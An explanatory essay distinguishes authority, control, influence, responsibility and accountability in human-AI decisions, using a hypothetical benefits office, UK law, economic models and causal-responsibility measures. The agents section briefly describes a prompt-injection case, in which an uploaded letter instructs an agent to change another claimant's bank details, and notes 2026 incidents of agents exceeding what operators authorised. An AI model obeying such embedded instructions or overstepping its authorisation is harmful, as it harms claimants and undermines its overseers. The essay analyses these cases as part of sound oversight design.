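# Control, authority, responsibility and influence in human-AI systems

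## Five things it can mean to be in charge

When a person and an AI system produce a decision together, several parties have some claim to be in charge: the person who signs it, the system that drafts it, the managers who configure the system and the company that built it. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers describe these parties' positions with words such as authority, control, influence, responsibility and accountability. The words overlap in everyday speech, but they mean different things and often apply to different parties.

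In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads 1,000 claims each week and recommends paying or refusing each one. An officer opens every file, spends 90 seconds on it and signs a decision, which takes 25 hours of her week. She is the signer, the person whose approval the procedure requires before the AI's recommendation takes effect. The AI recommends refusal in 300 files. In 100 of the 1,000, it makes an error, recommending either refusal for someone who qualifies or payment for someone who does not. The officer overrules the AI in 20 files, correcting 12 errors and overturning 8 correct recommendations. She therefore signs 96 wrong decisions, made up of 88 AI errors and 8 of her own, compared with the 100 that the AI alone would have made. A department head sets the policy that the AI applies, and a vendor built the system.

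Suppose that one of the 88 is a refusal, and a claimant who qualified for the benefit gets no money.

### Five questions about one refusal

Legal authority is the entitlement, given by law or by an organisation's rules, to make a decision that binds others. Here the officer had that authority because the rules gave it to her, regardless of how fast she works or how well she understands the file. Other rules could give it to someone or something else. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows a benefit decision to be made by an officer acting under the minister's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Lawyers can still argue about how far that permission extends. An article on automated welfare decisions in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* interprets the section as presuming human responsibility for running the computer, and warns that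 too little human oversight may amount to an unlawful delegation of authority.

A party has causal influence to the extent that a different input from it would have changed the outcome, whether or not it intended that effect. If the AI had recommended payment, the officer would very probably have signed a payment, since she follows the AI in 980 of 1,000 files. That rate alone does not prove the AI's influence, because in an easy file she might have reached the same answer without it. The officer's input mattered too, because the refusal could not have gone out without her signature. The department head's policy and the vendor's design also mattered, and both affect many files at once.

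Effective control is more demanding, since it requires being able to bring about the outcome one wants even when the other party's input favors a different one. Suppose the officer wants to pay everyone who qualifies, but the AI recommended against payment in this file. She had effective control if she was able to achieve her aim anyway.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a list that helps here. Human oversight means monitoring or reviewing an AI system, and it may or may not include the ability to change what the system does. For oversight to be effective at reducing risk, they argue, the person needs four things:

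- causal power, meaning an available action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know which action would avert it;
- self-control, meaning the freedom and attention to choose that action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to avert the risk.

They rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default. The officer has a real option, since her decision stands when she overrules the AI. What she lacks is probably knowledge, because she has only 90 seconds to notice that this file is among the 100. She corrects only 12 of them, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because an officer who could spot every error and did not care would have the same record.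 Sterz and colleagues present their account as one of several possible ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, keeps all four of their conditions and adds advice on making the overseer's job meaningful enough that people want to do it well.

The department head is in nearly the opposite position. A new policy from the head would change how all similar claims are treated from next week on, but the head never sees this claimant's file and could not have saved the claim.

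A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Philosophers commonly tie this to control and knowledge, as do Sterz and colleagues, who hold that their first three conditions for effective oversight are together sufficient for moral responsibility. Effective oversight is then moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If that is right, a well-meaning officer who had no way of spotting the error in 90 seconds is a poor target for blame. That would change if she could have sent doubtful files back for a longer look and never bothered to. It would also matter whether the department head knew of the 100 errors a week and changed nothing, and what the vendor knew when it sold the system. The office's weekly figures are not enough to settle these questions, because they cover only people's actions and the answers also depend on what people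 knew.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition from public administration, which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose any. If the claimant appeals and a tribunal calls on the officer to justify the refusal, she is accountable for it, even if she can honestly say only that the AI recommended it and she saw nothing wrong.

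The answers involve several parties, and none of them is in charge in every sense. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a person may have authority but little information, contribute expertise without authority, or have to answer for a process whose design they cannot change. The officer fits the first and third descriptions, and the vendor fits the second.

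Real workplaces show the same separation. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs around workplace AI in three domains, found clinicians who kept both the final decision and the accountability for it while the AI flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses. In another arrangement, the system had authority over the consequential decision, and the workers had to explain that decision to customers. "Authority" there seems to describe who actually made the decision, which may differ from who was supposed to make it under the employer's rules.

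| Concept | Question it answers | Kind of fact that settles it | Does it come in degrees? | Can a declaration hand it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Who was entitled to decide? | A law, delegation or organisational rule in force | Hardly, for a single decision; its scope can be wide or narrow | Yes, if whoever declares it has the power to confer it |
| Causal influence | Whose input changed the outcome? | A comparison with what would have happened had that input differed | Yes | No |
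| Effective control | Who could have steered it elsewhere? | What the party was able to do, given its options, knowledge, time and attention | Yes | No; a declaration can only supply means, such as a veto or more time |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves praise or blame? | What the party knew, could do and did, judged by a moral standard | Yes | No, though accepting a role can create new duties |
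| Accountability | Who must answer for it? | A duty to explain to a forum that can judge and attach consequences | The duty exists or it does not; the scrutiny can be light or severe | Largely; a rule can impose the duty, but a forum has to use it |

### What a declaration can change

The last column matters most in practice. A rule can confer authority but not control. Suppose the department head announces in a memo that, from Monday, the officer is in full control of every benefit decision. If the head has the power to delegate, the memo may well widen what the officer is entitled to do, and it may make her the one who answers to the tribunal. But on Monday she opens the same 1,000 files and spends 90 seconds on each, and the memo does not help her find the 88 errors she missed last week. A different memo that gave her ten minutes for each refusal and access to the claimant's documents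 might increase her control a good deal, but the increase would come from the time and the documents rather than from the memo itself.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguishes being in charge of a vehicle from controlling it. It creates a legal status called the "user-in-charge", which applies to a person when an authorised self-driving feature is engaged and that person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, "but is not controlling it". Under section 47, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. There are exceptions, including when the vehicle has signalled the user to take over and the time allowed for the handover has run out.

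Section 49 then treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of other legislation, so that a driver's remaining duties still fall on someone. It does not treat the user as having brought about any behaviour of the vehicle that they did not in fact bring about. A person can therefore be the driver in law without having caused the car's movements. These provisions were not in force when the Act passed, and the government aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

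A US federal aviation regulation, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. The rule assigns authority and responsibility together, but whether the pilot can steer the aircraft out of trouble depends on the aircraft, the automation and the pilot.

Unlike the pilot under this regulation, a person who signs off on a decision may not have control over it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) accepts a final human sign-off as the anchor for decisions that need an answerable person, such as medical and judicial ones, but only if the signer can exercise control. This is because responsibility must match actual control and authority.

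### Where the distinctions come from, and why ordinary words blur them

Three fields separated these meanings for different reasons. Lawyers needed to because the person entitled to act, the person who caused a harm and the person who must pay for it are often different people. Moral philosophers needed to in order to explain excuses. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack, and who causes the crash but may not deserve blame for it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, met the problem in cockpits and later in cars, where automation could do most of the steering while the human was still called the pilot or driver. A pilot who has lost track of what the autopilot is doing has the same authority as before take-off but less control.

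Everyday English blurs these distinctions, especially in the word "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story, which Johnson reprints, about a sea captain who drank every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because it was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it, though he always held the winter storms responsible, in the same causal sense. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for many deaths. Hart sorted these uses into four kinds: role, cause, liability and capacity. Johnson adds blameworthiness, which typically requires a sound mind, a failure to do what one was supposed to do, and a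 causal link to the harm.

"The officer is responsible for the refusal" is ambiguous in much the same way. It can mean that checking the file was her task, that her signature was a cause of the refusal, that she was at fault in signing, or that she owes the claimant something. The last is liability, a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can exist without fault. A company may be liable for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make it safe. Where the 1998 Act refers to an officer "responsible" for a computer's operation, the word most naturally means that the operation is the officer's task.

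Bovens notes that French, Portuguese, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and, at the time of writing, did not distinguish it from "responsibility". The French *contrôle* is also narrower and more reactive than the English "control", which covers orders, incentives and rules set in advance as well as checks made afterwards. Bovens therefore counts accountability as one form of control among several. In his scheme, a manager who gives an official orders is controlling the official but not yet holding anyone to account.

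*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) offers some evidence on how people without specialist training sort these ideas. It reports two online surveys on bail decisions, each with about 200 US residents and using real defendants' records. In one survey, an AI program or a person advised a judge; in the other, the AI or a human judge made the decision. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements expressing different notions of responsibility. Most of these notions fell into two clusters. The first was task, authority, power and obligation, and respondents ascribed more of all four to humans than to AI. The second was cause, blame, praise and liability, which they ascribed to humans and AI to a similar degree, except that they gave human decision-makers more praise than AI ones. The duty to justify the decision belonged to neither cluster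 and drew the strongest agreement.

So respondents distinguished being in charge of a task from being to blame for its result, and they distinguished answerability from both. The surveys provide much less evidence about control. The item for "power" covered only whether the adviser or decision-maker had the necessary skills, which is just one part of being able to steer an outcome. And in every story with an adviser, the judge followed the advice, so respondents never assessed a case like the officer's 20 departures, in which the human and the machine disagree.

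## Legal authority: who is entitled to decide

When the officer signs a refusal, the claim closes, and the claimant has to appeal or go without the money. If a visitor to the office signed the same form, the claimant's legal position would not change. Lawyers call the officer's ability to change that position a legal power, and explanations of the idea usually start with the work of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld.

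Hohfeld (1919), in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, distinguished two ways in which legal relations change. Some changes follow from events no person controls, such as a claimant reaching pension age. Others follow from facts a person can control, and whoever has paramount control over those facts has the power to make the change. In one of his examples, a person who receives a letter offering to sell a piece of land can bind both sides by posting an acceptance, unless the seller withdraws the offer first. Hohfeld called the seller's position a "liability", meaning exposure to a change in one's legal position rather than a duty to pay damages. The claimant has the same kind of liability, because the officer's signature can change the claimant's legal position.

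Holding a legal power is different from being physically able to use it, and also from being permitted to use it. Hohfeld gives the example of a landowner who has promised one person never to sell to another. The owner still has the power to make that sale, even though it would break the promise. Suppose the benefits office has an internal rule against signing refusals without reading the claimant's documents. An officer who ignores the rule is not permitted to sign, but her refusal probably takes effect until someone overturns it. An officer whose computer account is locked still has the power to refuse a claim but cannot use it.

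*Legal Power* (Lindahl and Reidhav 2017) separates power from permission and practical ability in much the same way, but adds that a person exercises a legal power only if showing an intention to produce the legal effect is essential to producing it. A signature shows that intention however long the signer thought, so the officer exercises her power even after a ninety-second review, though a court might later find fault with so brief a review.

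### How the power reaches the officer

Legal powers come from law, and Diver points out in *Legal Powers* that a person can have a power to give powers to others. In Hohfeld's analysis of agency, someone who appoints an agent to sell a house gives the agent a power to transfer it and becomes exposed to the agent's use of that power. He thought public officers, such as a sheriff selling property under a court's writ, had comparable powers. He also found the word "authority" "very ambiguous and slippery" in this area, because lawyers used it both for the act of authorising someone and for the powers that the act creates.

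British statutes give ministers far more decisions than they could make in person. Courts deal with this through the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case, under which officials normally exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own, not as a delegated one. A public body that delegates must keep enough supervisory control for the decision to be identifiable as its own, but this requirement does not apply under the Carltona principle. A decision can therefore legally be the minister's even if the minister has never heard of the claimant and exercised no control over the file.

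The Carltona principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered the detention without trial of the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order, but the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally. The detention was therefore unlawful, however well the junior minister had judged the case, and so were Adams's convictions for trying to escape from it. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), the court relied on how momentous the power was, since it allowed detention for a potentially unlimited time, and on the lack of evidence that personal decisions would overburden the Secretary of State. The think tank Policy Exchange has argued that the court misunderstood the principle, and it backed an amendment to reverse the ruling's legal effects.

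### What an AI system can do without holding the power

English law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights, duties and powers. Companies are legal persons, so a legal person need not be human, and a legislature could in principle extend the status to AI systems. For now, an AI system can take part in an official decision either by preparing it for someone who holds the power, as in the running case, or by carrying out a decision that the law attributes to someone else.

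The *Social Security Act 1998*, which lets a computer make benefit decisions, provides for the second arrangement as well as the first. All the decisions it covers are the Secretary of State's to make, and if a contractor may make one, so may the contractor's computer. If the benefits office stopped asking for signatures and let the AI issue refusals directly under the Act, the refusals would still be decisions of the Secretary of State. Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists a comparable provision in Australian social security law, which allows the departmental Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

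Because the power stays with a person or body, officials can truthfully deny that a machine decides anything. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by a law reform charity, records the UK benefits department's position that it does not make automated decisions. The department says automation replaces rules-based processing steps, not the decisions that the Secretary of State must make. JUSTICE accepts that the law requires the Secretary of State to make these decisions, but finds that automation is in many cases leading to significant errors. An error in a processing step carries through to the decision regardless of who has the power to make it.

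The law places some limits on how far the holder of a power can rely on a machine. The *Counsel* article mentioned earlier warns of unlawful "fettering of discretion", where an official who is supposed to weigh each case binds herself to a fixed rule. An officer who signed every recommendation as a matter of policy might be accused of this. The accusation would be harder to make against the officer in the running case, because she departs from the AI 20 times a week.

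Engineers would describe her office differently. *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) defines authority as what an actor is allowed to do, so a machine can have it. The paper applies this definition to a widely used ten-level scale of automation. At the level where a computer carries out its own suggestion once a human approves, it assigns authority "mostly to computer", because the human takes it over only by rejecting the suggestion. The benefits office works in a similar way, so an engineer using this scheme would assign most of the authority to the AI, whereas a lawyer would assign all of it to the officer.

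### Aghion and Tirole's model

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever actually makes the decision. They were writing about human organisations, where shareholders may be unable to control a board, or a board may approve whatever the executives propose. In their view, the gap comes from differences in information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but will not want to when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

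Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who makes proposals. They face at least three possible projects that look identical at first. The principal's favourite is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. Some projects are so bad that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing, which is worth zero. The principal can investigate, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The effort she needs, g(E), rises ever more steeply with E. The agent investigates too, and succeeds with probability e.

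If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, which measures his real authority, where E and e are the probabilities that the principal and the agent, respectively, are informed.

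An uninformed principal does best to approve the agent's proposal, because she expects to gain something from it and any gain is better than doing nothing. The agent's favourite project gives her αB on average, where B is her benefit from her own favourite and α, the congruence parameter, is above 0 and at most 1. At α = 1 the agent's choice is always as good for her as her own, and at α = 0.5 it gives her half as much on average.

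Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E). Raising E slightly means that she more often gets B, where she would otherwise have got αeB on average. She keeps investigating until that gain no longer covers the additional cost, written g′(E):

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left-hand side shrinks as e or α rises. The principal gains less from looking for herself when the adviser more often has an answer, or gives answers that suit her better. She therefore looks less, and the adviser in effect makes more of the decisions. Reducing her effort is the best response to good advice, so this can happen even if she is neither lazy nor intimidated.

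### The model in the benefits office

Suppose the officer learns enough to form her own view in 15% of files (E = 0.15) and the AI always has a recommendation (e = 1). The AI's proposal then determines the outcome in (1 − 0.15) × 1 = 85% of files, or 850 a week, although the officer holds all the formal authority.

The officer's record of overruling the AI overstates the AI's share of the decisions. She follows it in 980 of 1,000 files, which suggests that it decides 98% of them. But she forms her own view in 150 files, and in 130 of those she agrees with the AI, so she made those 130 decisions herself. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one rough measure of real authority, with a correction for subordinates who hold back proposals that they expect to lose. Even with that correction, the count cannot separate the 130 files she approved after forming her own view from the 850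 she approved without one.

A numerical example shows the effect of a better adviser. Suppose a correct decision is worth B and a wrong one is worth nothing, so an AI that is right in 90% of files has α = 0.9. Suppose also that the marginal cost of looking rises in proportion to E, at a rate that makes E = 0.15 the officer's best choice with that AI. Only the AI's accuracy changes between the rows.

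| AI's accuracy | Gain from looking | Officer's best E | Files the AI settles | AI errors caught | Wrong decisions signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20B | 0.30 | 700 | 60 of 200 | 140 |
| 90% | 0.10B | 0.15 | 850 | 15 of 100 | 85 |
| 95% | 0.05B | 0.075 | 925 | about 4 of 50 | about 46 |

Claimants as a group do better with the more accurate AI, so a fall in checking is not necessarily a failure. But a claimant whose file the AI gets wrong does worse, because the chance that the officer notices the error falls from 15% to 7.5%. These figures are slightly more favourable than the office's own, partly because an informed principal in the model never makes a mistake, so the model excludes the officer's 8 wrong overrulings.

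A heavier workload also reduces the superior's effort on each decision. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a superior who has m subordinates and whose effort cost depends on the total, mE. If the officer's files doubled to 2,000 a week, her best E with the 90% AI would halve to 0.075. Deadlines have a similar effect. In another extension, investigating delays the project, and the principal approves without investigating when α is high enough.

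Aghion and Tirole's 1997 paper is theoretical, and they say that real authority is hard to measure. Evidence from real workplaces fits their model only partly. A participant in *From Tool to Agent* described the AI's recommendation becoming the starting point for professional decisions, in an organisation that expected staff to use it that way. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. Real authority can evidently return to people without any change in the rules, and the model does not explain when this happens because the principal chooses E only once.

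### Where an AI differs from a human subordinate

Aghion and Tirole's agent wants perks, a career or an easier job, and he works harder when he expects to get his way. Under his condition, (1 − E)b = g′(e), where g is his own cost function, he investigates less when the principal interferes more. A principal might therefore take on too much work deliberately, since an overloaded principal can credibly promise not to interfere. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation in their model is always overloaded in this sense.

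Aghion and Tirole's argument for overload does not carry over to the benefits office. The AI draws no salary, and it produces a recommendation for every file however often the officer overrules it, so giving her 1,000 files a week cannot encourage it. There may be other justifications for her workload.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employee who has to work to learn anything, alongside an AI that finds the organisation's best option with a fixed probability and no effort. The employee tries less hard as the AI improves, whichever of them has the final say. The drop is larger when the AI has it, because the employee's findings then count only if the AI has found nothing. In the simplest version, with an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, the employee's effort is 0.1 under AI authority, compared with 0.55 if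 the employee has the final say and gets half as much from the AI's choice as from their own.

That gives an organisation a reason to leave formal authority with a person even when the AI is the better predictor. It can also make a mediocre AI worse than no AI. If the employee's choices are worth 80% as much to the organisation as the option it prefers, then in the same simple version of the model, the organisation gains from an AI with the final say only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues report no data, and the exact thresholds depend on their cost function. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) connects their result to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outpace the people evaluating them.

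The congruence parameter, α, also needs reinterpreting. For Aghion and Tirole, it measures how far two parties' preferences agree, and they assume that an agent who has any information has perfect information. But an AI's recommendation can be wrong because the system misread a payslip, even when the AI and the officer have the same aims. The table above includes such errors in α, which works for the arithmetic but hides which kinds of file they occur in. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the principal knows α, whereas the officer may know that the AI is right in 90% of files overall but not that it is right in only 60% of claims from, say, self-employed carers. She would then put too little effort into checking the files where checking would help most.

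The office cannot set α by itself either. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes a "stacked delegation", in which an organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has already fixed. The organisation can write prompts and design workflows, and its staff can phrase their questions, but neither can undo the vendor's training. Park measures this constraint by how far a system's behaviour would have to move before it favoured the other of two options. If the system recommends one option in 90% of runs under a neutral prompt, the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0.51, rising to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Park also compared an open-weight model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a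 legitimate reason to.

Park's tests used constructed management scenarios, so they do not show how a benefits system would behave. But they suggest that the department head's authority may not be enough to change the system's decisions. The head could adopt a more generous hardship policy, have staff write it into the prompt, and still get refusals, because the system's training limits how much the prompt can change its behaviour.

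Applying the model to the officer also assumes that she, like the principal, receives B when the decision is right. But she does not receive the claimant's money, and a correct refusal saves her nothing. Unless she cares about the outcome or expects someone to check, she gains less from looking than the formula implies. The true E could then be lower than a conscientious principal would choose.

Aghion and Tirole note that a principal approves automatically only when she can tolerate all the options. If one option would do real harm, and the agent can supply evidence that she can verify without effort, she can withhold approval until he has ruled that option out. The basic model does not include this tool, but the officer may have it. She could decline to sign any refusal that does not cite the document showing why the claimant fails to qualify. Using her formal authority to obtain information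 may do more for claimants than spending a few extra seconds on every file.

### AI agents and the other meaning of authority

So far the AI has only made recommendations, but an AI agent takes actions itself, such as updating records, sending letters or starting payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the standard models of human oversight assumed a classifier whose output goes to a person. When an agent acts first, the arrangement is closer to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, where the principal reviews the action afterwards and reverses it only if leaving it in place would be worse than reversing it. Recovering money already paid to a claimant is slow and unpleasant, so an officer who spots a small overpayment may let it stand.

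An agent usually acts under delegated credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that let it into other systems on somebody's behalf. Those systems check the credentials, but they generally cannot check whether anyone was legally entitled to make the decision behind their use.

Mark Miller's 2006 computer-security thesis, *Robust Composition*, distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the things it may access directly, and its authority is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose the office's agent has no access to the payment system but can add entries to a list of approved claims, and a separate program pays everyone on that list each night. The agent has authority, in this sense, to cause payments, although it has no permission to make them. An administrator who checks only the agent's permissions will underestimate its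 authority.

Such authority can end up serving the wrong person, as in the confused-deputy problem. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected billing file because it needed to record usage. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The compiler used its own permission to carry out the request and overwrote the billing records. Hardy proposed that users supply the permission along with the file's name, so that the program could not use its own by mistake.

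AI agents are unusually easy to confuse in this way because they take in instructions and data as the same kind of text. A claimant could upload a letter containing an instruction to change the bank details on another person's claim. The claimant has no permission to edit that record, but the agent does, and it may follow the instruction as if the officer had given it.

Recent proposals try to make delegation to agents more explicit. Tobin South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose extending existing login and access standards so that a credential identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the limits of its task. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) breaks authority down by action, so an organisation might let an AI propose and execute something but not approve it, redirect it or hand it to someone else. These measures can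 narrow what an agent is able to do and leave a record of who sent it, but they cannot give the agent a legal power that the person it acts for never had.

In security research, "authority" means what an agent can cause to happen, whether or not it is entitled to do so. The agent that can trigger payments through the nightly list has a great deal of authority in this sense, but no legal authority. An officer whose credentials have expired still has legal authority, despite having almost no authority in the security sense. In the 2026 incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, access to a system did not give the agents any right to use it.

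## Causal influence: whose input changes the outcome

A party can change an outcome without the right to decide it. The simplest way to find out whether a party's input changed the outcome is the but-for test, which lawyers use to decide who caused a harm. An input passes if the outcome would not have happened without it.

In the benefits office, every refusal depends on the officer's signature. The outcome depends on the AI's recommendation only in the files that she approves without forming her own view, which were 850 of the 1,000 in the calculation with Aghion and Tirole's model. In the rest, she would have decided the same way whatever the AI recommended.

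The test fails when an outcome has more causes than were needed to produce it. Suppose the office changes its procedure so that a claim is rejected if either the AI flags it or the officer, who no longer sees the flags, refuses it. One claim is both flagged and refused. Either input alone would have led to rejection, so neither passes the but-for test, even though together they account for the outcome.

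### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001, which *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) explains and extends. The idea is to describe a situation with variables, and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. For the rejected claim, let F be 1 if the AI flags it, O be 1 if the officer refuses it, and R be 1 if the claim fails. The equation is that R = 1 if F = 1 or O = 1. An input is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

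- The input and the outcome both actually occurred.
- In some contingency, meaning a chosen setting of other variables, changing the input changes the outcome. If the input stays as it was, the outcome must still occur in that contingency, even when variables on the path between the two return to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. The officer's refusal can be a cause, but her refusal combined with a sneeze cannot.

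In the contingency where the officer does not refuse (O = 0), the claim fails with the flag and succeeds without it, so the flag is a cause. The officer's refusal is also a cause, by the same reasoning with no flag (F = 0).

The second half of the middle condition rules out factors that would have caused the outcome if something else had not caused it first. Suppose the AI's flag closes the file in the morning, and the officer would have refused the claim that afternoon. The flag again fails the but-for test, because the claim was lost either way. But the officer never acted on the file, so it would be odd to count her intention as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes it because, in the contingency without a flag, her intention leads to a rejection only through a refusal that never took place. Once the refusal variable returns to its actual value of "no refusal", the claim survives,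 so the intention fails the condition.

This result depends on how the modeller sets up the case. A cruder model that had variables for the flag and the officer's intention, but not for whether she acted, would count both the flag and the intention as causes. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with an example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first.

### Degree of responsibility

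Halpern and Pearl's definition sorts inputs into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern add a number for how close each cause came to being decisive. An input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before a change in this input alone would change the outcome. If the input is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

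The main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so k = 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. The flag and the refusal were each enough to reject the claim, so each has a degree of 1/2, because removing one would make the other decisive.

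These numbers are not shares of a total, so they can add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 election, the six majority voters each have a degree of responsibility of 1, which adds up to 6. In the ordinary office procedure, when the officer approves a refusal without forming her own view, her signature and the AI's recommendation both have a degree of 1. So the officer's degree stays at 1 even though the AI was also fully decisive.

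Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A lone voter who decides an election 1–0 scores 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, though each of those 100 could fairly point out that 99 others voted the same way. The measure also doesn't always reflect the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement, considers one voter who controls a block of votes and another who controls only a few. If the model lets the first voter split the block, the second scores 1/2, even with a single vote against a block of 1,000. If the model forbids splitting, a voter facing a majority block can never affect the result and scores 0.

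The calculation also assumes that the facts and the workings of the situation are known (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*). To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they believed before acting. If one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and none of the marksmen know which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

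### Measuring influence over many decisions

An office that signs 1,000 decisions a week may want to know how much its officers contribute on average. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use a measure they call ResQu, short for responsibility quantification. For a person who chooses between two actions with the help of a system that gives one of two outputs, it is:

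H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action, Y is the system's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about the officer's next decision without any information about the file. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the AI's recommendation. The ratio of H(X|Y) to H(X) is the share of the uncertainty about her decision that the recommendation does not remove. It is 0 if the recommendation determines what she does, and 1 if her action is statistically independent of it.

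The paper also expands the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is a misprint. The correct expansion is H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about the action and the output together minus the uncertainty about the output.

If the officer in the running case departs from 2% of each kind of recommendation, she pays 6 of the 300 claims that the AI recommended refusing and refuses 14 of the 700 that it recommended paying, which makes 308 refusals in all. A 30.8% chance of refusal has an entropy of 0.891 bits. Once the recommendation is known, there is only a 2% chance that she departs from it, so the remaining entropy is 0.141 bits. Her score is 0.141/0.891, or about 0.16.

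The score is not the fraction of files she decided. It is much higher than her 2% departure rate because rare departures carry a lot of information, and it is close to the 15% of files in which she formed her own view only by coincidence. It also depends slightly on the direction of the departures, and would be 0.12 if all 20 had been refusals turned into payments.

### An operator with a score of zero

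*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors there alert a control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, across 30 containers, a short circuit makes a sensor report a full container as empty. If the operator trusts that alert, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs an average of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead climb up and look, but an unnecessary check delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels.

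An alert is true 99.975% of the time, while operators estimated that they could judge a container's state correctly from memory 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the container is empty is about 99.8%. The expected cost is then about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore to comply every time, so the alert completely determines the action and the operator's score is zero.

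The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory and asked how responsible the operator was in each. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and destroyed 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five assigned low responsibility, while the shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and production worker held the operator in the incident fully responsible. In the second, the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible, and the supervisor, quality manager and finance chief assigned only partial responsibility. In the third, the operator went to check the alert and found that it was correct. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay.

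Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal because only five people gave them. They compare the pattern to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character rather than their circumstances, and cite the laboratory work as showing it too. In the revised version of the laboratory paper, however, participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own.

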